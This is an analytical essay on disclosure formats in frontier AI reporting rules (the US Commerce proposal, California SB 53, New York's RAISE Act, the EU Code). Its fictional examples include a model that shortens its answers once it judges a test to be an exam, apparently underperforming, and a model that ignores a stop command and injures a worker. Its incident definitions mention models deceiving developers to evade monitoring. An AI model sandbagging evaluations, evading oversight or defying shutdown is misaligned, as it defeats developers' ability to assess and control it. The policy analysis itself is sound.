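# Fixed-field and narrative disclosure in frontier AI reporting rules

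## Fixed fields, set topics and free text in reporting rules

A few companies build the most powerful artificial intelligence models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They test the models for dangerous abilities before release and usually learn of faults before outsiders do. For a long time, the companies decided how much of this to tell the public. Since 2024, governments in the United States and the European Union have drafted or adopted rules on disclosure, including the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

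Each of the four collects some facts that fit in a form field, such as a release date or an owner's name, and some prose accounts of safety work. The mix varies, which matters because readers want different things from these reports. A researcher comparing five companies wants the same measurement from each, while an official worried about a new problem wants an engineer's description of what looked odd.

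### Three formats and one test result

A fixed field takes one short answer of a set type, such as a date, a number, a name or a choice from a list. A set-topic narrative is free text that must cover the topics the rule lists. An open narrative is free text whose content the writer chooses.

A fictional case shows how much turns on this. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps people without training in biology to do laboratory work. It gives forty such people the model and forty others an ordinary search engine, then sets everyone the same written test on why experiments fail. The people with the model score 62 per cent on average, the people with the search engine 41. As a fixed field, the result might look like this:

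> Average score, untrained participants with model access (per cent): 62

As a set-topic narrative, under a required heading such as "Results of risk assessments":

> We tested whether the model gives untrained people meaningful help with laboratory biology. Participants who used it did better than those who used a search engine. The difference stayed below the level at which we add safeguards, and we consider the remaining risk low.

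And as an open narrative, which no heading called for:

> While marking the test, we noticed that in nine of the forty sessions the model wrote that the questions looked like an exam, and its answers then became shorter. We had not set out to measure this, and we do not know why it happened. If the model could have done better, the score of 62 per cent is too low.

All three passages are honest. The fixed field gives the score but omits the 41 needed to interpret it. A second field would fix that, provided the person drafting the form thought to add one. The paragraph under the heading gives the comparison and the company's judgement but no numbers, and it still covers its topic. The last passage is the most informative for a worried reader, but the developer could have left it out without breaking any rule.

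Whoever drafts a reporting rule chooses its format, and the same fact can often be reported either in prose or in fixed fields. California and New York both require large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, which calls for prose. A form could instead have fields for the evaluator's name, the number of days of access and whether the evaluator saw the model before release (yes or no).

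One document can also combine these formats. Developers commonly publish a system card, also called a model card, with a new model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. SB 53, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), lets developers use such a card to publish the facts they must disclose about a model. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same provision. A single card may therefore contain a release date, a required summary of risk assessments and several pages on a topic the developer didn't have to cover.

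### Two choices separate from format

Both fixed fields and free text can be made public or sent only to regulators. In California, a developer must post a model's release date on its website, but it reports the date of a critical safety incident (one of a defined class of events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone) to a state office, in a report exempt from public records requests. For free text, the company must publish its frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk across its models, but the state does not publish any part of the summaries it receives on risks from the company's internal use of its own models.

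A late amendment to SB 53 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and had summaries sent to the state in confidence instead, according to a staff analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The disclosure format did not change. If outside researchers cannot compare companies on internal use, the confidentiality of those summaries is a more immediate reason than their format.

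A separate choice is who writes the questions. Legislators can write them into the law, or a regulator can write them later. Under the proposal that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would first email a short notification. The bureau would then send follow-up questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A follow-up question can call for a number ("How many operations did the training run use?") or an essay ("Describe how you protect the model from theft"). New York's law combines the two approaches by naming certain contents of a registration filing and letting the regulator require more.

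### Who must report, and about what

The American rules cover companies based on how much computing they use to train a model, a rough indicator of how capable the model may be. Both state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

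A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. The two laws require both kinds of developer to report incidents, and to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model. Only large frontier developers must include risk summaries in that report and publish a framework.

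The revenue threshold was 100 million dollars in an earlier version of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company that spends heavily on training but sells little falls below the threshold and gets the lighter duties, however capable its model. A proposed New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would close this gap by covering any developer that had spent more than a billion dollars on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

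The Commerce Department used the same 10^26 figure for training runs and added a second trigger for owners of computing clusters with fast links between the machines and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. When it published the proposal, the bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

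The EU threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" category if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models by decision. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's heavier duties but outside the American definitions. Smaller general-purpose models are subject to lighter EU duties.

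What the companies must assess differs as well. Catastrophic risk, in the California and New York laws, means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
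- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations, however large the total. The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader and includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

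| Instrument | Legal status, 4 December 2026 | Who reports | To whom | How often | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal | Proposal of September 2024, not in force | Anyone in the US above the training or cluster threshold | Bureau of Industry and Security | Quarterly, then answers to questions | Confidential |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The public; Office of Emergency Services | At each new model; internal-use summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | Framework and transparency report public; the rest confidential |
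| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | Framework and transparency report public; incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code of July 2025, under the binding AI Act | Companies that sign, with more duties for systemic-risk models | AI Office of the European Commission | Model facts on request; safety report when a model reaches the market | Mostly confidential |

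The Commerce proposal rested on an October 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's first RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in her memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed its replacement, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers can already register, and the state's deadline for doing so is the day the law takes effect, according to National Law Review's *New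 York RAISE Act*.

### What the legislators called for

California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported in a consistent and sufficient way. They concluded that "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required" to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. The New York bill, as introduced in January 2026, uses nearly the same wording: "Mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures by frontier developers are necessary".

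Neither law defines "standardized" or "objective". The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with the finding. According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and developers need only explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

This apparent contradiction may not be a real one, because a law can standardise the topics and leave the answers free. Some answers, such as a release date, come in a standard form anyway. Whether this is enough to justify the legislators' description depends on the reports that companies actually write. Three tests make the question more definite.

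### Comparison, verification, detection

The plainest reading of "standardized" is that a reader can compare two reports and see how the models, or the companies, differ. In the fictional biology case, scores of 62% from one company and 55% from another meet this standard only if both gave the same test to similar people under similar conditions. If each company picked its own test, the percentages measure different things, and the reader may be worse off than with prose because the numbers look comparable.

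Even a count of operations needs a convention. Under a note in the Commerce proposal, one multiply-and-add step, the basic unit of arithmetic in training, counts as two operations. The state definitions have no such note, so one company could report twice as many operations as another for an identical training run.

Verifiability is closer to "objective". A statement is verifiable when an outsider could refute it if it were false. The statement must rule something out, and the outsider must be able to get the evidence. A release date meets both conditions, since anyone who had used the model before that date could refute it. The score of 62 rules out every other score, but an outsider would need the test questions and the version of the model that the company tested, which may not be the version on sale. "We consider the remaining risk low" rules out very little. Prose can still be verifiable.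 For example, "an outside laboratory repeated the test in May" is easy to refute if no laboratory did.

The difference between fixed fields and free text matters legally because both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A wrong score is presumably much easier to prosecute than an overly optimistic description. An auditor with access to the company's records could also expose misleading statements. California's legislators cut independent audits from SB 53 before it passed, while a similar Illinois law, SB 315, includes them from the start of 2027.

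Detection has less to do with either adjective, but it was plainly among the legislators' aims, since another California finding refers to the need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. A report passes the detection test if a reader learns from it of a risk that the rule did not list. The passage about shortened answers would pass. A required score would not, even if it were 95 when everyone had expected 40, because the risk it measures was already listed. Adding a box marked "other" does not make fixed fields pass, because whatever a company writes in that box is free text.

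The open narrative is weak here because it depends on the developer's willingness to write it. If a report has no such passage, a reader cannot tell whether the company found nothing, did not look, or looked and did not report what it found. The evidence to look for is therefore a risk that outsiders first learned of from a company's own report, when no rule required the company to mention it.

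## The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal: a short notification, then questions from the agency

Of the four sets of rules, the Commerce Department's proposal left the most for the regulator to decide. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys industries that matter to national defence, proposed adding section 702.7 to its survey regulations. The section would have set who had to report and by when, and BIS would have written nearly all the questions afterwards.

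### From the first email to the last answer

The proposal would have applied to "covered U.S. persons": citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. They would have had to notify the bureau if they were crossing, or planned to cross within six months, the 10^26 threshold for training runs or the threshold for computing clusters. A cluster would have counted only if its network linked the machines at more than 300 gigabits per second. That would have excluded more clusters than President Biden's executive order, which set the figure at 100, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

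The procedure in the Federal Register notice runs as follows:

1. The company emails a notification by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, identifying the runs and clusters it plans for the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions. The company must answer all of them within 30 calendar days of receiving them.
3. If the notification or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a new version, and the bureau can repeat this until the filing is complete.
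4. If the bureau wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, but can ask for more.
5. A company with nothing further to report confirms this by email in each of the next seven quarters. After that it need not write again until it has new plans.

A company planning a large training run for September would have to notify the bureau by 15 April. If the bureau sent questions on 1 May, the answers would be due on 31 May. If it told the company on 10 June that an answer was incomplete, the company would have until 24 June to respond. If it then asked a clarifying question on 27 June, the reply would be due on 4 July, eleven days before the next notification. The bureau had no deadline for sending its questions, so the sequence could take longer.

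In May, the September model does not exist yet, so the company can describe its plans and its security but has no test results to send. Under the wording of section 702.7, the bureau's questions follow a notification of planned or current activity. A company that had finished its only large run would from then on just confirm that it had no such activity, perhaps while it was still testing the model. The bureau's preamble (the explanation printed before the rule) instead has companies affirm that they have no "additions, updates, or changes" to what they reported earlier, and new test results would count as an update. The difference matters for companies that do not train large models all year, since those that do would get new questions every quarter under either version.

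### Four topics and no form

The bureau's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics:

- ongoing or planned work on dual-use foundation models, including physical and cyber protections for the training process;
- who owns and possesses the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run a copy), and how the company protects them;
- the results of relevant red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find flaws, often by people playing the attacker, together with the measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives;
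- other information on the models' safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block such uses.

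The proposal has almost no fixed fields. The only item with a closed answer is the email confirming that a company has nothing to report. "Ownership and possession" could be answered with a name, and a red-team result with a number, but section 702.7 specifies no unit, test or list of choices for either. The notification must "identify" the planned activities, but the section doesn't state that it must include a model's name, a start date or an operation count. Biden's order told the department to collect the location and total computing power of each large cluster, the most obvious candidates for fixed fields, yet neither appears in the text of section 702.7. The bureau could have asked for both later, since it could ask about anything relevant. It would have prescribed the "form and manner" of the answers in instructions sent after a company had notified it.

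METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found a similar gap in the third topic. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) points out that the preamble lists the red-team results the government wants, such as tests of help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but the rule itself does not. METR asked the bureau to put the list in the rule. It also objected to a phrase about mitigations "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps to build a weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model, so METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety". This small slip would matter on a form, where a reader must know whether a high number is good or bad.

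A company that refused to answer would have risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown. The fine is far less than the cost of such a training run. The bureau would have had to keep the answers confidential. Under BIS's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), which proposed the survey regulations, the bureau may publish survey answers only if its Under Secretary decides that withholding them is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully discloses them otherwise faces criminal penalties. Without such a decision, only people inside the government could have used the answers to compare companies, whatever the format.

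### The January 2024 survey

The bureau had already sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot. The 2024 notice gives the survey's date and purpose but does not reproduce its questions.

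A comment by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group of nearly 400 companies, gives a partial view of the agency's questions. SIIA (2024) mentioned benchmarks (standard scored tests) that the survey collected to assess models' general performance, and questions about evaluations for dangerous abilities. It also asked the bureau to let companies give "more open-ended, explanatory responses" to certain questions, which suggests some of the existing ones accepted only short answers. It seems to have been concerned about questions on pauses in development or deployment, the role of outside evaluators, and safeguards in the model as opposed to the product built on it. SIIA did not quote any of the questions, though, and a lobby group will naturally complain about the most awkward ones.

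If this reading is right, the bureau was inclined to use a fair number of fixed fields. Most of its surveys of other industries already collect data on a standard set of subjects, such as employment, finance and supply chains, and add a few questions specific to the industry.

### What commenters wanted from the questions

The research group METR made the most detailed case for fixed fields, giving the bureau a list of named tests for each area of risk. For cyberattacks, the list included the share of tasks a model solves on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security challenges. For biology, it included accuracy on two question sets and the results of studies comparing people with and without a model's help. METR wanted many of these figures to come with test conditions, such as the time allowed, the number of attempts and whether the company had trained the model to refuse harmful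 requests. For security, it proposed a checklist of which measures a company had adopted from each of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Answers in that form would have met the condition for a fair comparison of scores.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, also recommended set categories so that red-team results could be compared and interpreted. Chaudhry suggested a short anonymous profile of each evaluator, with items such as years of experience, type of employer and any conflict of interest. But he thought summary figures were not enough. Companies usually report a mean or a median, and for a biological attack the rare extreme result matters most, because one incident could be catastrophic. In the fictional biology test described earlier, an average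 of 62 per cent could hide two participants who scored above 95. Chaudhry wanted the raw data, including outliers that a company might discard as one-offs.

Industry also asked for standardisation, but largely for a different reason. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that OpenAI wanted the bureau to limit itself to "standardized" information relevant to national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for a standard questionnaire developed through open consultation, and for predictable surveys that collect only essential data. Such a form protects the company from open-ended demands. It may also help the reader, but a form with five easy questions would satisfy CCIA and be of little use to METR. The two sides agreed on how to count training operations. Both CCIA and SIIA wanted the bureau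 to adopt the method that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had worked out.

The case for free text is strongest where a question asks about a judgement. SIIA gave the example of pauses. If the form had asked "Did you pause development after a dangerous result? (yes/no)", a company that found a problem, added safeguards and carried on would have to answer "no", and would look more reckless than it was. SIIA made a similar point about outside evaluators, who give useful advice but are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release. A question that assumed they made that decision would get a misleading answer. Both complaints seem fair, but free text also lets a company that ignored a bad result avoid the word "no". A yes/no field followed by a box for explanation would answer most of SIIA's complaint and still record whether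 the company paused.

SIIA also warned that general benchmarks are imperfect proxies, that companies may game them and that the field will move on to others. METR agreed that newer tests would replace some of those on its list. The remaining disagreement is about how to change the questions. Because section 702.7 contained no form, the bureau could have dropped an outdated test without issuing a new rule. CCIA wanted time for consultation before each change, which would have made the surveys more predictable but slower to adapt. Frequent changes would also have made it harder to compare answers from year to year.

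An ownership field raises a different difficulty because it assumes that the model has an owner. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the second topic does not suit open-source projects, where many people contribute informally and it is often unclear who owns or possesses the model. This objection to the 2024 rule was somewhat theoretical, since by the bureau's assessment the companies above its thresholds were all well-resourced technology companies. But when even a large company publishes its model's weights, it is hard to say briefly who possesses them.

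Several commenters doubted that quarterly questions would pick up surprises, whatever their format. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen abilities within a week of finding them. He also proposed a confidential channel for employees, because researchers often have a "nuanced understanding" of a model that standardised reports may miss. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made similar requests in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asking for reports between quarters and a voluntary reporting route for staff and third parties. The fourth topic, "other information", partly addresses this concern, but it governs what the bureau asks, so an official must either suspect something before asking about it or ask a question broad enough for the company to volunteer it.

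### Hours and deadlines

The bureau estimated that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. The trade groups divided this by 15, the bureau's upper estimate of the number of companies covered, and got 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) called this the maximum per company. It is the minimum, because the same total spread over five companies would be 1,000 hours each.

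Even so, 333 hours a year is only about 83 a quarter, or two weeks' work for one person. The Chamber listed the teams that would have to contribute, including the engineers who run the computing clusters, red-teamers, sales forecasters and lawyers, and it seems unlikely that they could all do their part in that time. But none of the three trade groups offered its own estimate, even though some companies had already completed the January survey. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) calls the cost minimal compared with that of building such models, which is surely right for companies of this size.

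The Center for AI Policy supported the proposed quarterly schedule, while the Chamber wanted annual reports. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted half-yearly ones, and CCIA asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for half-yearly reports and more time.

### After the order's revocation

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in October 2024 that the bureau would probably adopt an amended version of the rule soon. None of the leading developers that had commented opposed mandatory reporting as such, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, did. It argued that the Defense Production Act, the law behind the surveys, is an emergency statute that the government should not use for this purpose in peacetime. Bullock considered this legal argument weak because section 705 of the act is broadly worded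 and the act defines national defence to cover much more than weapons. He thought the main danger to the rule was that a new administration might scrap it.

The January 2025 revocation came before the bureau had issued a final rule. Two months earlier, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the text as a proposal. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, the US government's list of regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025, has nine entries for the Commerce Department, but not this rule. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal or took no further action on it. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have made them harder to cancel.

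The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but did not repeal the Defense Production Act. The bureau had sent its January 2024 survey without section 702.7, so a later administration could presumably send another.

The bureau never sent a question under the two-step design, so nobody knows how it would have worked. Section 702.7 did not require the bureau to ask every company the same questions, so their answers might not have been comparable. After several rounds of answers, an official could have seen whether the 30-day replies were more specific than companies' public reports, and whether "other information" ever included a risk that the bureau had not thought of. The January survey might offer some evidence on both points, but the companies' answers to it are confidential.

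## California's SB 53: seven basic facts and a safety summary in prose

California's legislators put nearly all of their questions in the statute, so a company can read them before it trains a model. The Commerce Department would have written its questions after a company had notified it. The table sorts SB 53's reporting duties by format, using the law's text in AGORA.

| Document | Fixed fields | Set-topic narrative | Reader |
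|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, all frontier developers | Website, contact route, release date, languages, output types | Intended uses, restrictions on use | Public |
| Transparency report, extra content from large developers | None | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' part, other steps taken | Public |
| Frontier AI framework, large developers | None | Ten topics | Public |
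| Change to the framework, large developers | None | Justification, within 30 days | Public |
| Internal-use summaries, large developers | None | Summary of any risk assessment | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report, all frontier developers | Date, link to internal use (yes/no) | Why the incident qualifies, short description | Office of Emergency Services |

Everything that companies must publish about safety is therefore prose. The public fixed fields describe the product.

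### Seven facts about a model

The transparency report is due by the time a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Giving an outside laboratory access to a model mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so it does not require a report.

A hypothetical company might give its home page, an email address for enquiries, a release date of 3 March 2026, a list of twelve languages, and text and images as the output types. It might then say that it intends the model for writing, programming and research, and that it forbids using the model to develop weapons. Someone who knew the product could complete all seven items this way in ten minutes.

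Even the simple fields leave room for interpretation. The statute does not explain what it means for a model to "support" a language, for example. A model trained on text from across the internet will answer in a hundred languages, some of them badly. One company might list only the twelve languages it has tested while another lists all hundred, which would make the second company's model look more capable than it is.

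The seven items don't include test scores, thresholds, the amount of computing power used or even the model's name, although no company would publish a report without the name. The law depends on the 10^26 computing threshold, but a reader can't tell from the required items whether a model crossed it. If a company publishes no report for a model, outsiders have to guess whether the model was below the threshold or the company broke the law.

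The legislators recognized a related problem and told the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, aiming for definitions that outsiders can verify. The department took public comments until June 2026 through a form with a section for each definition, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It could recommend a threshold that is easier to check, but it has no mandate to propose adding a computing field to the transparency report, because its review covers only the three definitions.

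How often a company reports depends on what it considers a substantial modification. A developer that updates its model eight times in a year must publish eight reports if it treats every update as substantial, but one if it counts only the update that added a new kind of output. The company explains how it decides this in its framework, which it writes itself.

### The four summaries

Large frontier developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

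The summary of results is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a test score, but it does not have to include a number, and the statute does not specify a test. "The model did not reach any of our thresholds" is arguably a complete summary.

The same holds for outside evaluators, the narrowest of the four subjects. Here are two invented answers:

> External experts contributed to our assessment of biological and cyber risks before release.

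> Two outside laboratories had the model for nine working days in February, and neither saw our own results. One tested whether it would help with biological weapons, using a version we had not trained to refuse. The other tested only our safeguards against hacking.

The longer answer lets a reader judge how much the outside opinion is worth. Nine days is not long, and nobody outside the company tested the unprotected model's hacking abilities. The shorter answer could describe six months of work by fifty specialists or an afternoon with two. The act doesn't define "contributed", though a court might decide that the word does not describe an extent. A reader also can't conclude that the company with the longer answer did more, since it may only have written more.

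### When a system card is enough

Companies can include the transparency report in a system card, so they need not write the same thing twice. But the seven basic facts then need not appear together, in a set order, or under a set heading. A researcher who wants the release dates and languages of ten models may have to search ten long documents for facts that would fit in a small table.

The act also encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice. This is the only provision in SB 53 that allows for an open narrative in the transparency report, and the passage about shortened answers in the fictional biology test would fall under it.

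### Ten topics for the framework

A large developer must follow its published framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
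4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
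9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

Under the second topic, the word "approaches" means a company must describe how it defines its thresholds, which is not quite the same as disclosing the thresholds themselves. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis of SB 53 (2025) describes the bill as requiring companies to disclose capability thresholds in both their protocols and their reports, and to document the safeguards they apply when a model exceeds one. The enacted text is looser. A company would find it hard to describe its approach without mentioning any threshold, but it could describe one as "meaningful help to a person without training" without giving a number.

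A company also has a reason to stay vague. The state can seek up to a million dollars for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. If the framework promises extra safeguards whenever untrained people score above 60 per cent on a laboratory test, a prosecutor can check whether the company kept that promise. A violation is much harder to prove if the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards". The fine is small for companies of this size, and they may worry more about bad publicity, but a precise promise makes both more likely. However, a company may also want to look more serious than its competitors, and precision is a good way to do that.

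### The frameworks in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses companies' general safety practices rather than their compliance with California law, comments on two of the published frameworks. It credits Google DeepMind with updating its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and deployment inside the company. It credits Meta with publishing a framework that gives more detail on how the company identifies risks. Both changes fit the ten topics, but neither helps a reader decide which company would stop sooner.

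The institute's complaints about Google DeepMind also fit the topics. It recommended making the thresholds measurable and dividing them by level of risk. Under SB 53, thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a framework without them can be lawful. The institute also found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives. A form could settle that with one fixed field, "Who can stop a release?", whereas the ninth topic lets a company write at length about governance without naming anyone.

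Another recommendation was that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". A large developer in California may weaken such a commitment if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The justification is free text on one required topic. Readers at least learn from it that something changed, which they might otherwise discover only by comparing two long documents line by line.

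Comparing frameworks on substance takes a lot of work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The researchers had to develop the criteria themselves, then find the relevant information in each company's prose.

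### Summaries of internal use

A company can use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or to help train the next model. It does not have to publish a transparency report during that time, but it must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. It must send these summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it sets itself and communicates in writing.

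The act does not specify what these summaries must contain, so they need not name the model, give the number of employees who use it or describe what it may do without approval. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that made none in a given quarter may have nothing to send. The tenth framework topic narrows this loophole slightly, since a company must follow the approach to internal use that it has published.

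The schedule could matter more than the format. If a company chose to report every January and began using a powerful model internally in February, the state might not read about it for eleven months. The act does not specify whether a yearly schedule is reasonable or who decides. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, so researchers cannot see which schedules companies have chosen.

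### Reporting an incident

A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or hurt;
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

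The reporting mechanism must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. The date and internal use are fixed fields, and the other two are prose. The reasons could also have been a fixed field, since there are only four grounds. That would have let the state count incidents by type without interpreting the answers.

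Suppose that on 3 March a model running laboratory equipment for its developer ignores a command to stop, and a technician is burned. The company's safety team learns on 20 March that the model was to blame. The company has 15 days from discovery, so it must report by 4 April. The four elements would look something like this:

> Date: 3 March. Reasons: loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury. Statement: a model kept operating heating equipment after an operator told it to stop, and one employee was burned. Internal use: yes.

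Nothing here shows whether the company met its deadline. The deadline runs from discovery, but the listed date is that of the incident, so a report filed 32 days after the incident looks late although it is on time. The state could add the date of discovery as a simple fixed field without new legislation, because the mechanism must *include* the four elements and can include others.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act does not specify what this warning must contain. A company that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to. In the laboratory case, the state might never learn why the model ignored the command, even if the company worked it out in May.

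Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a secure portal where developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The page does not reproduce the portal's questions, so the four elements in the statute remain the best public guide to the form. Posting a blank copy would help outsiders, and there seems to be little reason to keep the questions secret, even though companies' answers may need protection.

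### The yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. The state's register entry for this duty, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates through 2038 and has a column for a link to each report. From the same date, the Attorney General must produce a similar report on disclosures by employees.

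The act does not specify any figures for the incident report, so the office could publish a count for each of the four grounds or a few paragraphs. With so few companies, it is hard to give useful detail while preserving anonymity. If the state received one report in a year, "one incident involving loss of control" would be anonymous but nearly useless, and another sentence of detail might let people in the industry recognise the company. CalMatters (2025) had already described the law's transparency measures as stopping short of full public visibility.

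The count could also leave out incidents reported by the public but not by the developer. The report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Why topics and not a form

SB 53 followed SB 1047, an earlier bill also by Senator Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, a means of shutting models down and outside audits, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom as wanting regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

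Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its June 2025 report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, used "trust but verify" as its motto and did not endorse a particular bill. In July, Wiener amended SB 53 to draw on the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

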